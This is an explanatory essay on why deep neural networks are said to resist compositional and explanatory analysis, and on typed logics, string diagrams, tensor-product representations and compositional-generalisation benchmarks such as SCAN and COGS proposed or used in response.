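# Why neural networks resist compositional and explanatory analysis, and the typed logics proposed in response

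## The critique and the ideas it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a large set of examples and adjusts the weights slightly, until the error is small. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers of weights, and nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots, depend on it.

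Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but will usually still not know what most of the weights are for. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that brains and large collections of molecules are complex systems too. It attributes the particular difficulty of deep networks to the features they learn, which people cannot readily interpret.

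One critique of deep learning sharpens this complaint into two claims:

- Claim A: a deep network has no compositional equational presentation. There is no list of meaningful building blocks, with equations between them, from which one could work out what the network does.
- Claim B: a deep network supplies a "how" without a "why". It provides the steps that lead to an answer and no reason for the answer.

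A person could accept either claim and reject the other. A circuit can have a complete set of equations even if nobody remembers its purpose, and people explain their decisions every day without equations.

### A network worked by hand

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, and a small network has to raise an alarm when their readings, x₁ and x₂, differ by more than one degree. Three functions are enough:

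- A₁(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁)
- R(u, v) = (max(0, u), max(0, v))
- A₂(h₁, h₂) = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A₁ and A₂ are affine maps, which means that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. R applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to each number separately, so negative numbers become zero. The network is the composition f = A₂ ∘ R ∘ A₁, which applies A₁ first, then R, then A₂. A positive output means "alarm".

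If the readings are 3 and 5 degrees, A₁ turns them into (−2, 2). R turns that into (0, 2). A₂ gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the alarm goes off.

The network would be useless without the ReLU step, because if A₂ followed A₁ directly, the two differences would cancel and the output would be −1 for every pair of readings. Large ReLU networks have the same form, with a longer chain of functions and far more weights.

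In this toy example, the middle number h₁ is how far the first thermometer reads above the second, and h₂ is how far it reads below. The middle numbers have these meanings because a person chose the weights with them in mind. A training algorithm adjusts the weights based on the final output, so the middle numbers it produces need not have meanings that anyone could name.

Every network is trivially compositional in its wiring, since it is a chain of functions, but Claim A is about meaning and also requires equations.

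### Generators, equations and meanings

An equational presentation uses two lists to describe a family of systems. The first contains generators, the basic pieces used to build everything else. The second contains equations, which specify when two constructions count as the same.

Boolean expressions are a familiar case. The generators are the constants "true" and "false" and the operations NOT, AND and OR. Three of the usual equations are:

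- p AND (q OR r) = (p AND q) OR (p AND r)
- q OR (NOT q) = true
- p AND true = p

These suffice to simplify a clumsy expression by rewriting it one step at a time:

(x AND y) OR (x AND NOT y)
= x AND (y OR NOT y)
= x AND true
= x

In English, "it is raining and it is Tuesday, or it is raining and it is not Tuesday" means the same as "it is raining". Trying all four combinations of true and false would also confirm this. But an expression in thirty variables has more than a billion combinations, while the rewriting above takes three steps whatever expressions replace x and y.

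*Context-Free Languages of String Diagrams* (2024) formally defines a finite presentation as a finite collection of generators and a finite collection of equations, each with a left side and a right side. The equations are needed because different written terms can describe the same thing. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025), where the generators are logic gates, gives an example in which quite different terms describe exactly the same connections between gates, and equations are needed to treat those terms as equal.

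The rewriting example also shows the difference between syntax and semantics. Syntax is how an expression is built from its parts, and semantics is what the expression means, here a truth value for each choice of x and y. The long expression and the bare x differ in syntax but have the same semantics. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) gives the standard example of a semantics that respects structure. If "p; q" means "run program p, then run program q", then the meaning of "p; q" is the function that p computes followed by the function that q computes, and it depends on nothing else about p and q. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that the meaning of a whole can be derived from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. This principle is commonly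 credited to the logician Gottlob Frege.

A string diagram is a way of drawing syntax. Boxes are processes, wires are the types of data that pass between them, and boxes can be joined end to end or stacked side by side. In the thermometer network, two wires enter box A₁, two run from it to separate ReLU boxes, two run from those to box A₂, and one leaves A₂. These diagrams can be more exact than text. Piedeleu and Zanasi compare running a resource-intensive process g once and copying its result with copying the input and running g twice. Ordinary notation writes both as f(g(x), g(x), y), but their diagrams differ.

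A functor, which is a map between two systems of composable processes that preserves composition, connects the drawing to numbers. It assigns a set of values to each wire and a function to each box. Because it preserves composition, the function for two boxes in sequence is the composition of their individual functions. Replacing ReLU with another function changes the semantics but not the drawing.

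### Claim A: no equations between meaningful parts

With these notions in hand, the argument for claim A has four premises:

1. A description is compositional in meaning when the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and the way they fit together.
2. Reasoning with such a description also takes equations, so that one can tell when two arrangements of parts come to the same thing.
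3. The parts that a network comes with (weights, neurons, layers) have no settled meanings, because training checks only the final output.
4. No other way of dividing up the network yields parts that do have them.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Without it, the argument shows only that nobody should expect to read a network neuron by neuron. Gauderis and colleagues would accept something close to the third premise. They note that a network's layers need not match intelligible units of computation, partly because the same computation can often be spread over more or fewer layers. They do not accept the fourth premise, and their paper is about how to search for better parts.

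Swan, Nivel and colleagues (2022) state claim A most strongly in *The Road to General Intelligence*, a book that argues for a different route to general-purpose AI. They borrow an old example, a goat that walks into a restaurant. People who have never experienced this can still foresee the loss of hygiene by combining what they know about goats with what they know about restaurants. Some of the best-known deep learning researchers have argued that networks do something similar when they combine the features of one layer in many ways to form more abstract features in the next. Swan and colleagues reply that this is only composability, a matter of syntax, because one can plug any feature into any other and nothing constrains what the features represent or what the combinations compute. They grant that only differentiability is compositional from end to end. If each layer has a well-defined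 slope, then so does the whole network, and training relies on this.

Some of the book's supporting evidence is out of date. It cites the Neural GPU, an early network trained on long arithmetic, which had trouble with sums that carry across many digits, and GPT-2, a 2019 model with a shallow grasp of language. Later systems do far better, so those failures are now weak evidence, but the complaint about structure does not depend on them.

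An older version of the view concerns behaviour. According to *Break It Down* (2023), researchers historically saw neural networks as non-compositional systems that match new inputs to learned templates. The paper treats it as an open question whether trained networks find compositional solutions on their own. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reviews breakthroughs in getting networks to reproduce compositional behaviour. These results are good evidence against the prediction that networks could never process the sentence about the goat in the restaurant. They are weaker evidence against claim A, because a network may process every such sentence correctly by a mechanism that nobody can describe in parts.

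Drawing a network as a diagram does not make it interpretable either. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) draw a wide range of models as string diagrams, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. But they note that a transformer's internal components typically come with no interpretation. They say the problem is that networks lack "explicit meaningful structure", where "meaningful" matters because structure of some kind is easy to supply.

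Piedeleu and Zanasi treat the lack of equations for neural networks as a gap in the research rather than an impossibility. They note that one line of work uses string diagrams heavily to describe how networks learn, but does not investigate presentations of those diagrams by generators and equations. They expect that algebraic methods that already work for Boolean circuits may extend to networks over the real numbers, once researchers understand the various architectures algebraically. The ZX-calculus, a diagrammatic language that generalises quantum circuits, is a precedent. It has a complete set of equations, so whenever two diagrams have the same meaning, one can prove it by rewriting alone. It is therefore risky to claim that no presentation exists for a network's wiring and input–output behaviour. Equations alone, however, would not show whether the generators mean something to a person.

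### Claim B: a how without a why

Claim B has an argument of its own:

1. The weights, together with the order of operations, give a complete account of the steps from input to output.
2. A list of steps does not answer a why-question about the output.
3. Nothing else in the network answers it.

For the thermometers, the how-explanation is the sequence (3, 5), (−2, 2), (0, 2), 1. A why-explanation would be that the readings were two degrees apart and the limit is one. The why-explanation is shorter and applies to other readings, and the owner can learn from it what would have prevented the alarm.

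*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) illustrates the distinction with birds. Aerodynamics and the way wings generate lift explain why birds can fly, while the way feathers, muscles and bones work together explains how they fly. The paper connects this to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. It also argues that the two kinds of explanation need not look alike. Symbols and rules could correctly describe the problem people solve when they think, while the mechanism in their heads is more like a neural network.

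The bird example causes some trouble for claim B. A bird does not contain an explanation of lift, so if a mechanism must contain the explanation of why it works, birds fail the test along with networks and most machines. The third premise may well be true without identifying a defect specific to deep learning. It matters more whether someone can supply a good explanation from outside, and whether that explanation would be faithful to what the network computes.

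The first premise is weaker than it looks. All of a network's arithmetic is available, but Gauderis and colleagues observe that complete knowledge of its low-level components still leaves its behaviour opaque. They also sort the questions differently from the critique. In their account, post-hoc methods try to answer questions such as "Why did the model make this particular decision?" by explaining a finished model from its behaviour. Mechanistic research takes the network apart to answer the harder question of how the model solves a whole class of problems. On this view, we still lack an intelligible account of how the model works.

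Claim B also has to be limited to the outputs of particular networks to be plausible, because researchers can answer some why-questions about networks in general. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* mentions theoretical bounds which, though loose, help explain why networks often generalise better when they train on more data. But such a bound doesn't help a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's network turned them down.

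Walid Saba, an AI researcher who writes in Communications of the ACM, holds claim B in its strongest form, that no explanation can ever come from a deep network. He also comes closest to joining the two halves of the critique, since he argues that networks lack explanation because they lack compositionality, as nobody can reverse the way a network combines its values. But his argument does not use equational presentations. Swan and colleagues draw other consequences from the lack of compositionality, mainly that a system generalises weakly and cannot revise its own knowledge in a structured way. Their remedy includes types.

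### Terms, types and proofs

A term is an expression in a formal language, such as a program. A type classifies terms. The judgement "t has type A", in symbols t : A, is the basic statement of type theory. For example, the function double(n) = n + n maps natural numbers to natural numbers, so double : ℕ → ℕ, where ℕ is the type of natural numbers and the arrow marks a function from one type to another. A type checker, a program that verifies such judgements, will accept double(4) and reject double("Tuesday") before the code runs.

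The type ℕ → ℕ is not very informative, because squaring and the function that always returns 0 both have it. Richer type systems let a type depend on a value. nLab's *type theory*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the example of the type of days of the month. This type depends on the month, since 31 is a day of January but not of April. Such types can express requirements as exact as "the output is twice the input".

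The Curry–Howard correspondence matches propositions with types and proofs with terms, so proving a proposition means writing a program of the matching type. "A and B" corresponds to the product type A × B, whose terms are pairs ⟨a, b⟩ with a in A and b in B. "A implies B" corresponds to the function type A → B.

Consider "(A and B) implies A". The matching type is (A × B) → A, and a program of that type is first(p) = π₁(p), where π₁ picks out the first member of a pair. One can read it line by line in both ways:

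| As a program | As a proof |
|---|---|
| Take an input p of type A × B | Assume "A and B" |
| Compute π₁(p), which has type A | From "A and B", conclude A |
| The function from p to π₁(p) has type (A × B) → A | Therefore "(A and B) implies A", with no assumption left over |

Given a pair containing evidence for A and evidence for B, the program applies the rule π₁⟨a, b⟩ = a and returns only the evidence for A. But no program has the type A → (A × B) for every A and B, because a term of type A is not generally enough to build a term of type B. Correspondingly, "A implies (A and B)" is not a law of logic.

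One complication is that the logic of plain type theory is weaker than Boolean logic. It does not include the law "q or not q", which the rewriting about rain and Tuesday used, though one can add the law as an axiom. The other complication is that a type rarely determines which program one has. For example, "(A and A) implies A" has two obvious proofs, one that returns the first member of the pair and one that returns the second. If A is ℕ, both programs have the type (ℕ × ℕ) → ℕ, but given the pair ⟨3, 5⟩, one returns 3 and the other returns 5.

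### The proposed pairing

The term could be read as the how, since it contains the steps, and the type as the why, since it is a logical statement that the steps provably satisfy. If this reading is right, a typed program has both parts of an explanation, while a bare network has only the term.

Existing work supports parts of this idea without stating it outright. Swan and colleagues object that deep learning has essentially one type, the numeric vector, which leaves the meaning of everything between input and output unconstrained. They want types with explicit constraints, so that people can verify a system against them, though they concede that types may be of little use at the level of single pixels. *Enriched Lawvere Theories for Operational Semantics* (Stay, 2017) starts from a more practical need. Programmers make mistakes, and giving programs a formal meaning lets people check that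 a program will do what its author wanted. Later work on native type theory goes further and derives a type system from a language's definition.

The thermometer network shows how much the pairing can explain. One of h₁ and h₂ is always zero and the other is the size of the gap, so f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂| − 1. One could therefore give the network a type that amounts to "the output is positive exactly when the readings differ by more than one degree", with this algebra as the proof. This would explain why the alarm went off at 3 and 5, since the gap was two degrees and the type guarantees an alarm for any gap above one. It would not explain why the owner chose one degree, and the proof would still hold if the owner had meant two.

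The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* rejects as simply wrong the common view that logic and probability models are interpretable while networks are not. Its example of a model that looks interpretable is a well-known causal diagram in which rain or a sprinkler makes the sidewalk wet. The same doubt applies to a type such as "returns true exactly when it has rained", because the type checker has no way to connect the word "rained" to actual rain.

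The pairing of term with "how" and type with "why" is therefore a claim to test, and the thermometers are an easy test because their specification existed before the network did. Recognising cats would be a harder test, since people train networks to do it largely because nobody has managed to specify in logic what counts as a picture of a cat.

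## Three senses in which a network can be compositional

Claim A can be about a network's wiring (how its layers connect), its meaning (what its internal states stand for) or its behaviour (whether it can handle new combinations of familiar material). The claim is false about wiring and unsettled about meaning. For behaviour it is a matter of degree, and scores keep changing as models improve.

### Wiring: layers compose, and so does training

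Layers compose as functions, as they did in the thermometer network. It is less obvious that training also composes. Suppose one layer has a rule for learning to turn a into b, and the next has a rule for learning to turn b into c. The training examples for the two together are pairs (a, c). The second layer can learn from these, because its input is whatever the first layer currently produces and its target is c. But the first layer needs a target value of b, and the examples don't provide one.

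Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, fill this gap with what they call a request function. In their definition, a learner from A to B consists of a set P of possible parameters and three functions:

- the implementation I(p, a), which computes an output from the parameter p and the input a
- the update U(p, a, b), which returns a new parameter after seeing the example (a, b)
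- the request r(p, a, b), which returns a corrected input, one that would have brought the output closer to b

When two learners are joined, the second one's request serves as the first one's target.

Two layers with one weight each are enough to see this work. Each layer multiplies its input by its weight. The error is half the squared difference between output and target, and the step size is 0.1. For a layer with weight w, input x and target y, the rules are then:

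- new weight = w − 0.1 · x · (wx − y)
- request = x − w · (wx − y)

Let the first weight be 2 and the second 0.5, and let the training example be a = 1, c = 2.

1. Going forward, the first layer gives 2 · 1 = 2 and the second gives 0.5 · 2 = 1. The output is one short of the target.
2. The second layer trains on the pair (2, 2). Its new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 · 2 · (1 − 2) = 0.7, and its request is 2 − 0.5 · (1 − 2) = 2.5.
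3. The first layer trains on the pair (1, 2.5). Its new weight is 2 − 0.1 · 1 · (2 − 2.5) = 2.05.

One can also treat the whole network as a single function, the product of both weights and the input. The slope of the error is then (1 − 2) · 0.5 · 1 = −0.5 with respect to the first weight and (1 − 2) · 2 · 1 = −2 with respect to the second. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its weight gives 2.05 and 0.7 again. These weights raise the output from 1 to 1.435, which is closer to 2.

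Fong and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree, given a fixed step size and a suitable error function. In their terms, gradient descent (the method of adjusting weights in the direction that reduces error) is a functor. So turning each layer into a learner and then composing the learners gives the same result as composing the layers first and turning the whole into a learner. The proof uses the chain rule from calculus. The backward messages are those that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, sends from later layers to earlier ones.

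The theorem requires that, for any given output, the slope of the error determines the target uniquely. Squared error meets this condition, but cross-entropy, another common choice, does not quite, because its slope is undefined at outputs of exactly 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes smooth functions, and ReLU has a corner at zero. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) treats ReLU separately, giving it a backward rule that lets a correction through when the input was positive and blocks it otherwise.

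Their framework also extends the idea beyond layers. The basic unit is a parametric lens, a box with inputs, outputs and parameters through which information flows both ways. The network, the error function and the learning rate are all such boxes. They describe optimisers such as Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, in the same language, and they apply it to Boolean circuits as well as to networks over the real numbers. They also wrote a small software library based on the framework, and a model built with it was as accurate as an equivalent one in Keras, a mainstream deep learning library.

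These results show how much Swan and colleagues conceded when they granted that differentiability is compositional, since the whole training procedure comes with it.

But the theorem does not explain what anything in a network means. In the example, the first layer's target of 2.5 is a result of the arithmetic and doesn't represent anything. Fong and colleagues do not require their learners to learn well, so the definition admits an update rule that makes every answer worse. Because the theorem covers good and useless networks alike, it cannot be used to determine what a particular network has learned.

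### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about meaning

The classic argument about meaning comes from a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their target was connectionism, the proposal that neural networks are good models of the human mind. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, go through the paper closely and defend its main criticism. The argument from systematicity has four steps:

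1. Human abilities are systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and anyone who can infer A from "A and B" can do so whatever A and B happen to be.
2. The best explanation has two parts. Thoughts are built from constituents that keep their meaning from one thought to the next, and mental operations are sensitive to how those constituents are arranged.
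3. Symbolic systems have both features by design. In a neural network, the only basic relation between the units that carry content is a causal one, where activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another.
4. So the design of neural networks does not explain systematicity. Someone could build a network that behaves exactly like a symbolic system, but then the symbolic system would do the explaining and the network would only be the hardware.

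A companion argument starts from productivity. Setting aside limits of memory and lifespan, there is no longest thought a person can think. Brains are finite, so people must produce this unlimited range by repeatedly applying a finite set of rules to a finite stock of parts. The argument from systematicity is stronger because it assumes only that no one has "punctuate competence", the ability to understand one sentence but none of its close relatives, and not that thought is unbounded.

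The first step has exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that some expressions, such as idioms, are not compositional, and later philosophers have questioned how far systematicity extends even in ordinary language. The more important limit for claim A is that Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded only that nothing in a network's design guarantees meaningful constituents, not that networks cannot have them. They had "no principled objection" to networks that implement symbolic systems. Woydt and colleagues point out that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict them, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would.

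The argument therefore supports the third premise of claim A, that the parts a network comes with have no settled meanings, but not the fourth, that no other way of dividing the network yields parts with settled meanings.

### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered with a way to store structured information in lists of numbers, or vectors. *Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a separation of "what" from "where". The "what" is a filler, such as John, and the "where" is its role in the structure, such as the one who loves. Each filler and each role gets a vector, and the tensor product binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's. The sum of these bindings represents the whole structure.

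Here is a small example, which leaves out the verb and records only who loves whom. Let John be (2, 1) and Mary (1, 3). Let the role "lover" be (1, 1) and the role "loved" be (1, −1). With a semicolon between the rows of each table, "John loves Mary" is built as follows:

- John as lover: (2, 2; 1, 1)
- Mary as loved: (1, −1; 3, −3)
- the sum: (3, 1; 4, −2)

To find the lover, one multiplies the entries of each row by the matching entries of the role (1, 1), adds the products, and divides by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the answer is (2, 1), which is John. The role (1, −1) gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the answer is (1, 3), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles.

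"Mary loves John" comes out as (3, −1; 4, 2), so the representation distinguishes the two sentences. Adding the vectors for John and Mary would instead give (3, 4) for both. John's own vector is also the same in both sentences, as the second step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires. The drawback is size, because the number of entries is the length of a filler times the length of a role, and it multiplies again when structures are nested. Many practical systems use compressed versions.

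The philosopher Tim van Gelder, also writing in 1990, drew a distinction that fits this case well. Composition is concatenative when the whole literally contains its parts, as the printed sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". Composition is functional when there are general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back, whether or not the whole contains them. The tensor product is functional without being concatenative, since John's vector (2, 1) is nowhere to be seen in (3, 1; 4, −2). On van Gelder's view, symbolic AI had simply assumed that composition must be concatenative. (Saba's argument depends on the claim that ordinary networks offer no such way back to the parts.)

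Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that this was not enough. The constituents of a written sentence are physically present and can have effects. If John's vector can only be recovered from a table of numbers, they argued, it is not present to cause anything and cannot explain why thoughts about John are systematically related.

Smolensky and colleagues describe an experiment that bears on this objection. An ordinary network, with no tensor products built into it, learned to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Researchers found that a tensor product of the words and their positions approximated the network's internal code extremely well. When they edited this code directly, subtracting the vector for "twice" and adding the one for "thrice", the output changed from two jumps to three. In a harder case, they replaced five words of an eight-word command this way, and the network's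 13 output actions became the 30 that were correct for the new command.

If changing a constituent changes the output in exactly the right way, it is hard to argue that the constituent has no causal role. This network, at least, can be divided into parts with known meanings that combine according to a rule, so the fourth premise of claim A is not true of all networks. The example is favourable, however, because the command language is tiny and artificial and the training data broadly covered its possible combinations. In large language models, researchers have to search for candidate parts among the model's learned features, without such a simple grammar to guide them.

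### Nefdt's puzzle about meaningful parts

*A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines* (Nefdt 2020) presents the difficulty of finding parts as a puzzle that starts from two principles. The first is that if the meaning of a whole comes from the meanings of its parts, it must have meaningful parts. The second is that to know the meaning of a whole expression, we must be able to identify those parts. A part counts as meaningful if it plays a significant role in fixing the meaning of the whole. The "it" in "it is raining" does not, although grammar requires it.

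Nefdt then separates three ways for a system to be compositional:

- Process compositionality: the system arrives at the whole by combining meaningful parts.
- State compositionality: one can divide the result into meaningful parts, however it came about.
- Outcome compositionality: the outputs have compositional structure.

One of these can hold without another. Nefdt adapts an example about a child named Arthur, who knows that people say "rain is falling" in the same circumstances as "it is raining", and who also understands "this is an apple". Arthur cannot understand "this apple is falling". He learned "rain is falling" as a unit, so he does not work out its meaning from the words, although the sentence has meaningful parts and he may recognise that it does.

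Nobody can say which parts of a network are meaningful. The architecture is known because engineers choose it, but training repeatedly adjusts the weights, and Nefdt argues that this makes it extremely hard to isolate any stable meaning. It is also unclear which parts of an input are relevant to the network, and this uncertainty carries over from each layer to the next. Nefdt concludes that we cannot attribute process or state compositionality to deep networks, and that performance tests measure only the outcome.

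This conclusion is weaker than claim A. Nefdt allows that networks may use compositional rules, and says only that we cannot tell. The appeal to training also proves less than it seems to, because people want to explain the finished network, whose weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions. The network that learned "jump twice" had gone through the same kind of training, yet researchers could identify its parts. Nefdt suggested training different networks on the same data to look for shared structure, and removing components to see what changes. The puzzle is probably best read as describing how little anyone knew in 2020 about the insides of language networks.

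### Behaviour: SCAN, COGS and learning to learn

Most research has tested behaviour because meaning inside a network is hard to observe. Researchers usually train a network on some combinations of words and rules and test it on others. Fu and Liu (2026) specify in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* that every basic element and rule in the test must also occur in training, but no combination in the test may occur there. If a network fails, the cause therefore cannot be that a word or rule was missing from its training.

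Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known of these tests, SCAN, in 2018. The network must translate simple commands into actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. The difficulty depends on how the data is split between training and testing. In the "jump" split, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes it, the network sees "jump" only on its own during training, but sees "run" and "walk" in many longer commands. It must then handle longer commands that contain "jump". In the "length" split, the test commands require longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time, were almost perfect on a random split, but got only about 14% right on the length split and about 1% on the jump split.

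COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tests whether networks can produce the logical structure of English sentences. For "a hedgehog ate the cake", the correct output represents an eating event with a hedgehog as the eater and a cake as the thing eaten. Networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds, but only 16–35% on those that used familiar words and structures in new combinations. *CompoST* (2025) mentions one typical failure, the switch between "gave the cake to Liam" and "gave Liam the cake". It also reports that accuracy fell sharply on structurally new questions in CFQ, a test of translating questions into database queries.

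In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a different kind of training, meta-learning, could close much of the gap. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems, called episodes, to get better at learning. Each episode had its own hidden grammar for turning eight made-up words into sequences of dots in six colours. One word might stand for red, and another might mean "repeat the previous part three times". The network, a standard transformer, saw a few solved examples and had to solve new ones, then moved on to another episode where the same words meant something else. Lake and Baroni concluded that the network equalled or exceeded people at systematic generalisation, and they presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

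Woydt and colleagues re-tested the published model and were not persuaded. In 179 of 200 validation episodes, they found that the combination of grammar operations had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word named which operation. The model could therefore have memorised these combinations and learned only which word named which operation in each new episode. They also ran every test question ten times. In the three worst episodes, the model got 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right. In one of these, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice", although the examples were enough to tell them apart.

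The finding about overlap is the more serious of the two. The three low scores rule out perfect systematicity, but they come from the worst episodes in the set, so they are weak evidence of typical performance, and people also make mistakes on such puzzles.

### Where the scores stand in 2025 and 2026

Specialised methods have more or less solved the older tests. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that several reach perfect or near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but only with extra training data or drastic changes in architecture that have not been shown to scale beyond these tests. A system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars, without any SCAN examples. Ordinary transformers trained directly on SCAN in the same study handled the normal split but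 failed on longer sequences and new command templates.

General-purpose language models do less well when they learn these tasks from examples. Fu and Liu trained two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce the correct answers word by word. Reinforcement learning then had them generate whole answers and rewarded the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

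| Model and training | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | CFQ, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised only | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, with reinforcement learning | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen, supervised only | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 80.5 |

COGS scores are far above those of 2020, but the length split is still hard. A more detailed reward, with partial credit for correct elements and structure, raised Llama's score on that split only to 23.4%. Fu and Liu found that the supervised models often defaulted to combinations that were frequent in training. Reinforcement learning mainly helped the models put the right answer first. When models could submit several attempts, supervised and reinforcement learning performed about equally well, so the correct answer was often already among the supervised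 models' candidates.

Training data and architecture matter as well as the learning method. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that adding examples of equivalent compositions to the fine-tuning data significantly improved how well two pre-trained models predicted the output of computer programs. In a simpler test of architecture, Smolensky and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of five digits but withheld every sequence with a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place, and so on. They trained 100 networks of each design. None of the older recurrent networks learned the task perfectly, compared with about a third of the transformers and more than two thirds of the transformers with built-in tensor products. Even the best design did not succeed every time, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

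In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested larger models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a certain park is. They measured the "compositionality gap", the share of cases where a model could do each step separately but not both together. Among Llama 3 models, the gap shrank from 72% with 1 billion weights to 39% with 405 billion. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better, though unevenly. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, while DeepSeek's reasoning model only reduced its gap from 41% to 31%.

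*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six strong models on logic problems requiring longer and longer chains of reasoning, and all six got worse as this depth increased. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. A much smaller model with 4 billion weights, trained specifically on such problems, still solved 40% at depth 28, and only one of the six matched it. Stronger models have come out since, so these depths probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026.

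*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) still describes language models as unreliable at compositional generalisation, though able to solve superhuman tasks. It proposes a better harness, the software around a model that controls what text it sees and which tools it can use. In the paper's recursive harness, the model writes code that can cut a long input into pieces, send each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combine the answers.

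They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks only and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed those on the short ones. Without the harness, the model often did better on the short tasks, but this carried over poorly to the long ones. The harness therefore supplies much of the composition, in program code that a person can read. The network still has to choose a good way to split the task and answer each piece correctly.

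The old prediction that networks would fail badly at new combinations no longer holds in general. Their performance still tends to decline as problems get longer or deeper, at a rate that depends on the model, its training and the software around it.

### From behaviour to mechanism

A perfect score would not show whether a network processes sentences compositionally. *From Frege to chatGPT* illustrates this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. They would agree on what every sentence means, but only the first would understand the language compositionally.

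Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker then understands it in others. SCAN's "jump" split is a similar test. Passing such a test rules out pure memorisation, but a network can generalise to new cases without going through the meaningful intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 with 3 billion weights appears to do this on some questions. They examined questions it answered correctly, using a technique that translates a network's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite appeared along the way, such as "authentic" between "bogus" and "auténtico". But they found no trace of the director when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director.

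Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and much more strongly related to the geometry of the model's vectors (r² = 0.65). The model tended to skip the step when adding one fixed vector to the input got close to the answer. This shortcut generalises, since the same vector can work for films that were not used to calculate it. Failing to detect a step does not prove that it is absent, but a second decoding method and direct interventions on the model also indicated that the model skipped it.

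Failure is also inconclusive. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds numbers by combining digits according to a rule, but it cannot show the sum of two twelve-digit numbers. A network has similar limits because its fixed number of layers allows only so many steps before it must produce an output. Zhang and colleagues begin from the observation that models often solve short versions of a task but fail at long ones. Such a model may lack a general rule, or it may have one but fail to retain the information the rule applies to.

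A system can also combine parts correctly but have the wrong meaning for one of them. When the meta-learning model treated "twice" as "thrice", some of its wrong answers were exactly what a compositional system with that one wrong definition would produce. Others were incoherent, so the wrong definition cannot explain all the errors. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires examining the individual answers or, better, the network's internal states, because both count as wrong in the test score.

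## Describing a network by generators and equations

Claim A is false for ReLU networks if it is taken literally to mean that deep networks have no equational presentation. The gap that Piedeleu and Zanasi noted in their 2023 survey concerned only the diagrams that describe how networks learn. The survey also cites a calculus from 2021 that can express any ReLU network and, like the ZX-calculus, has a complete set of equations. A second calculus, based on logic, followed in 2026.

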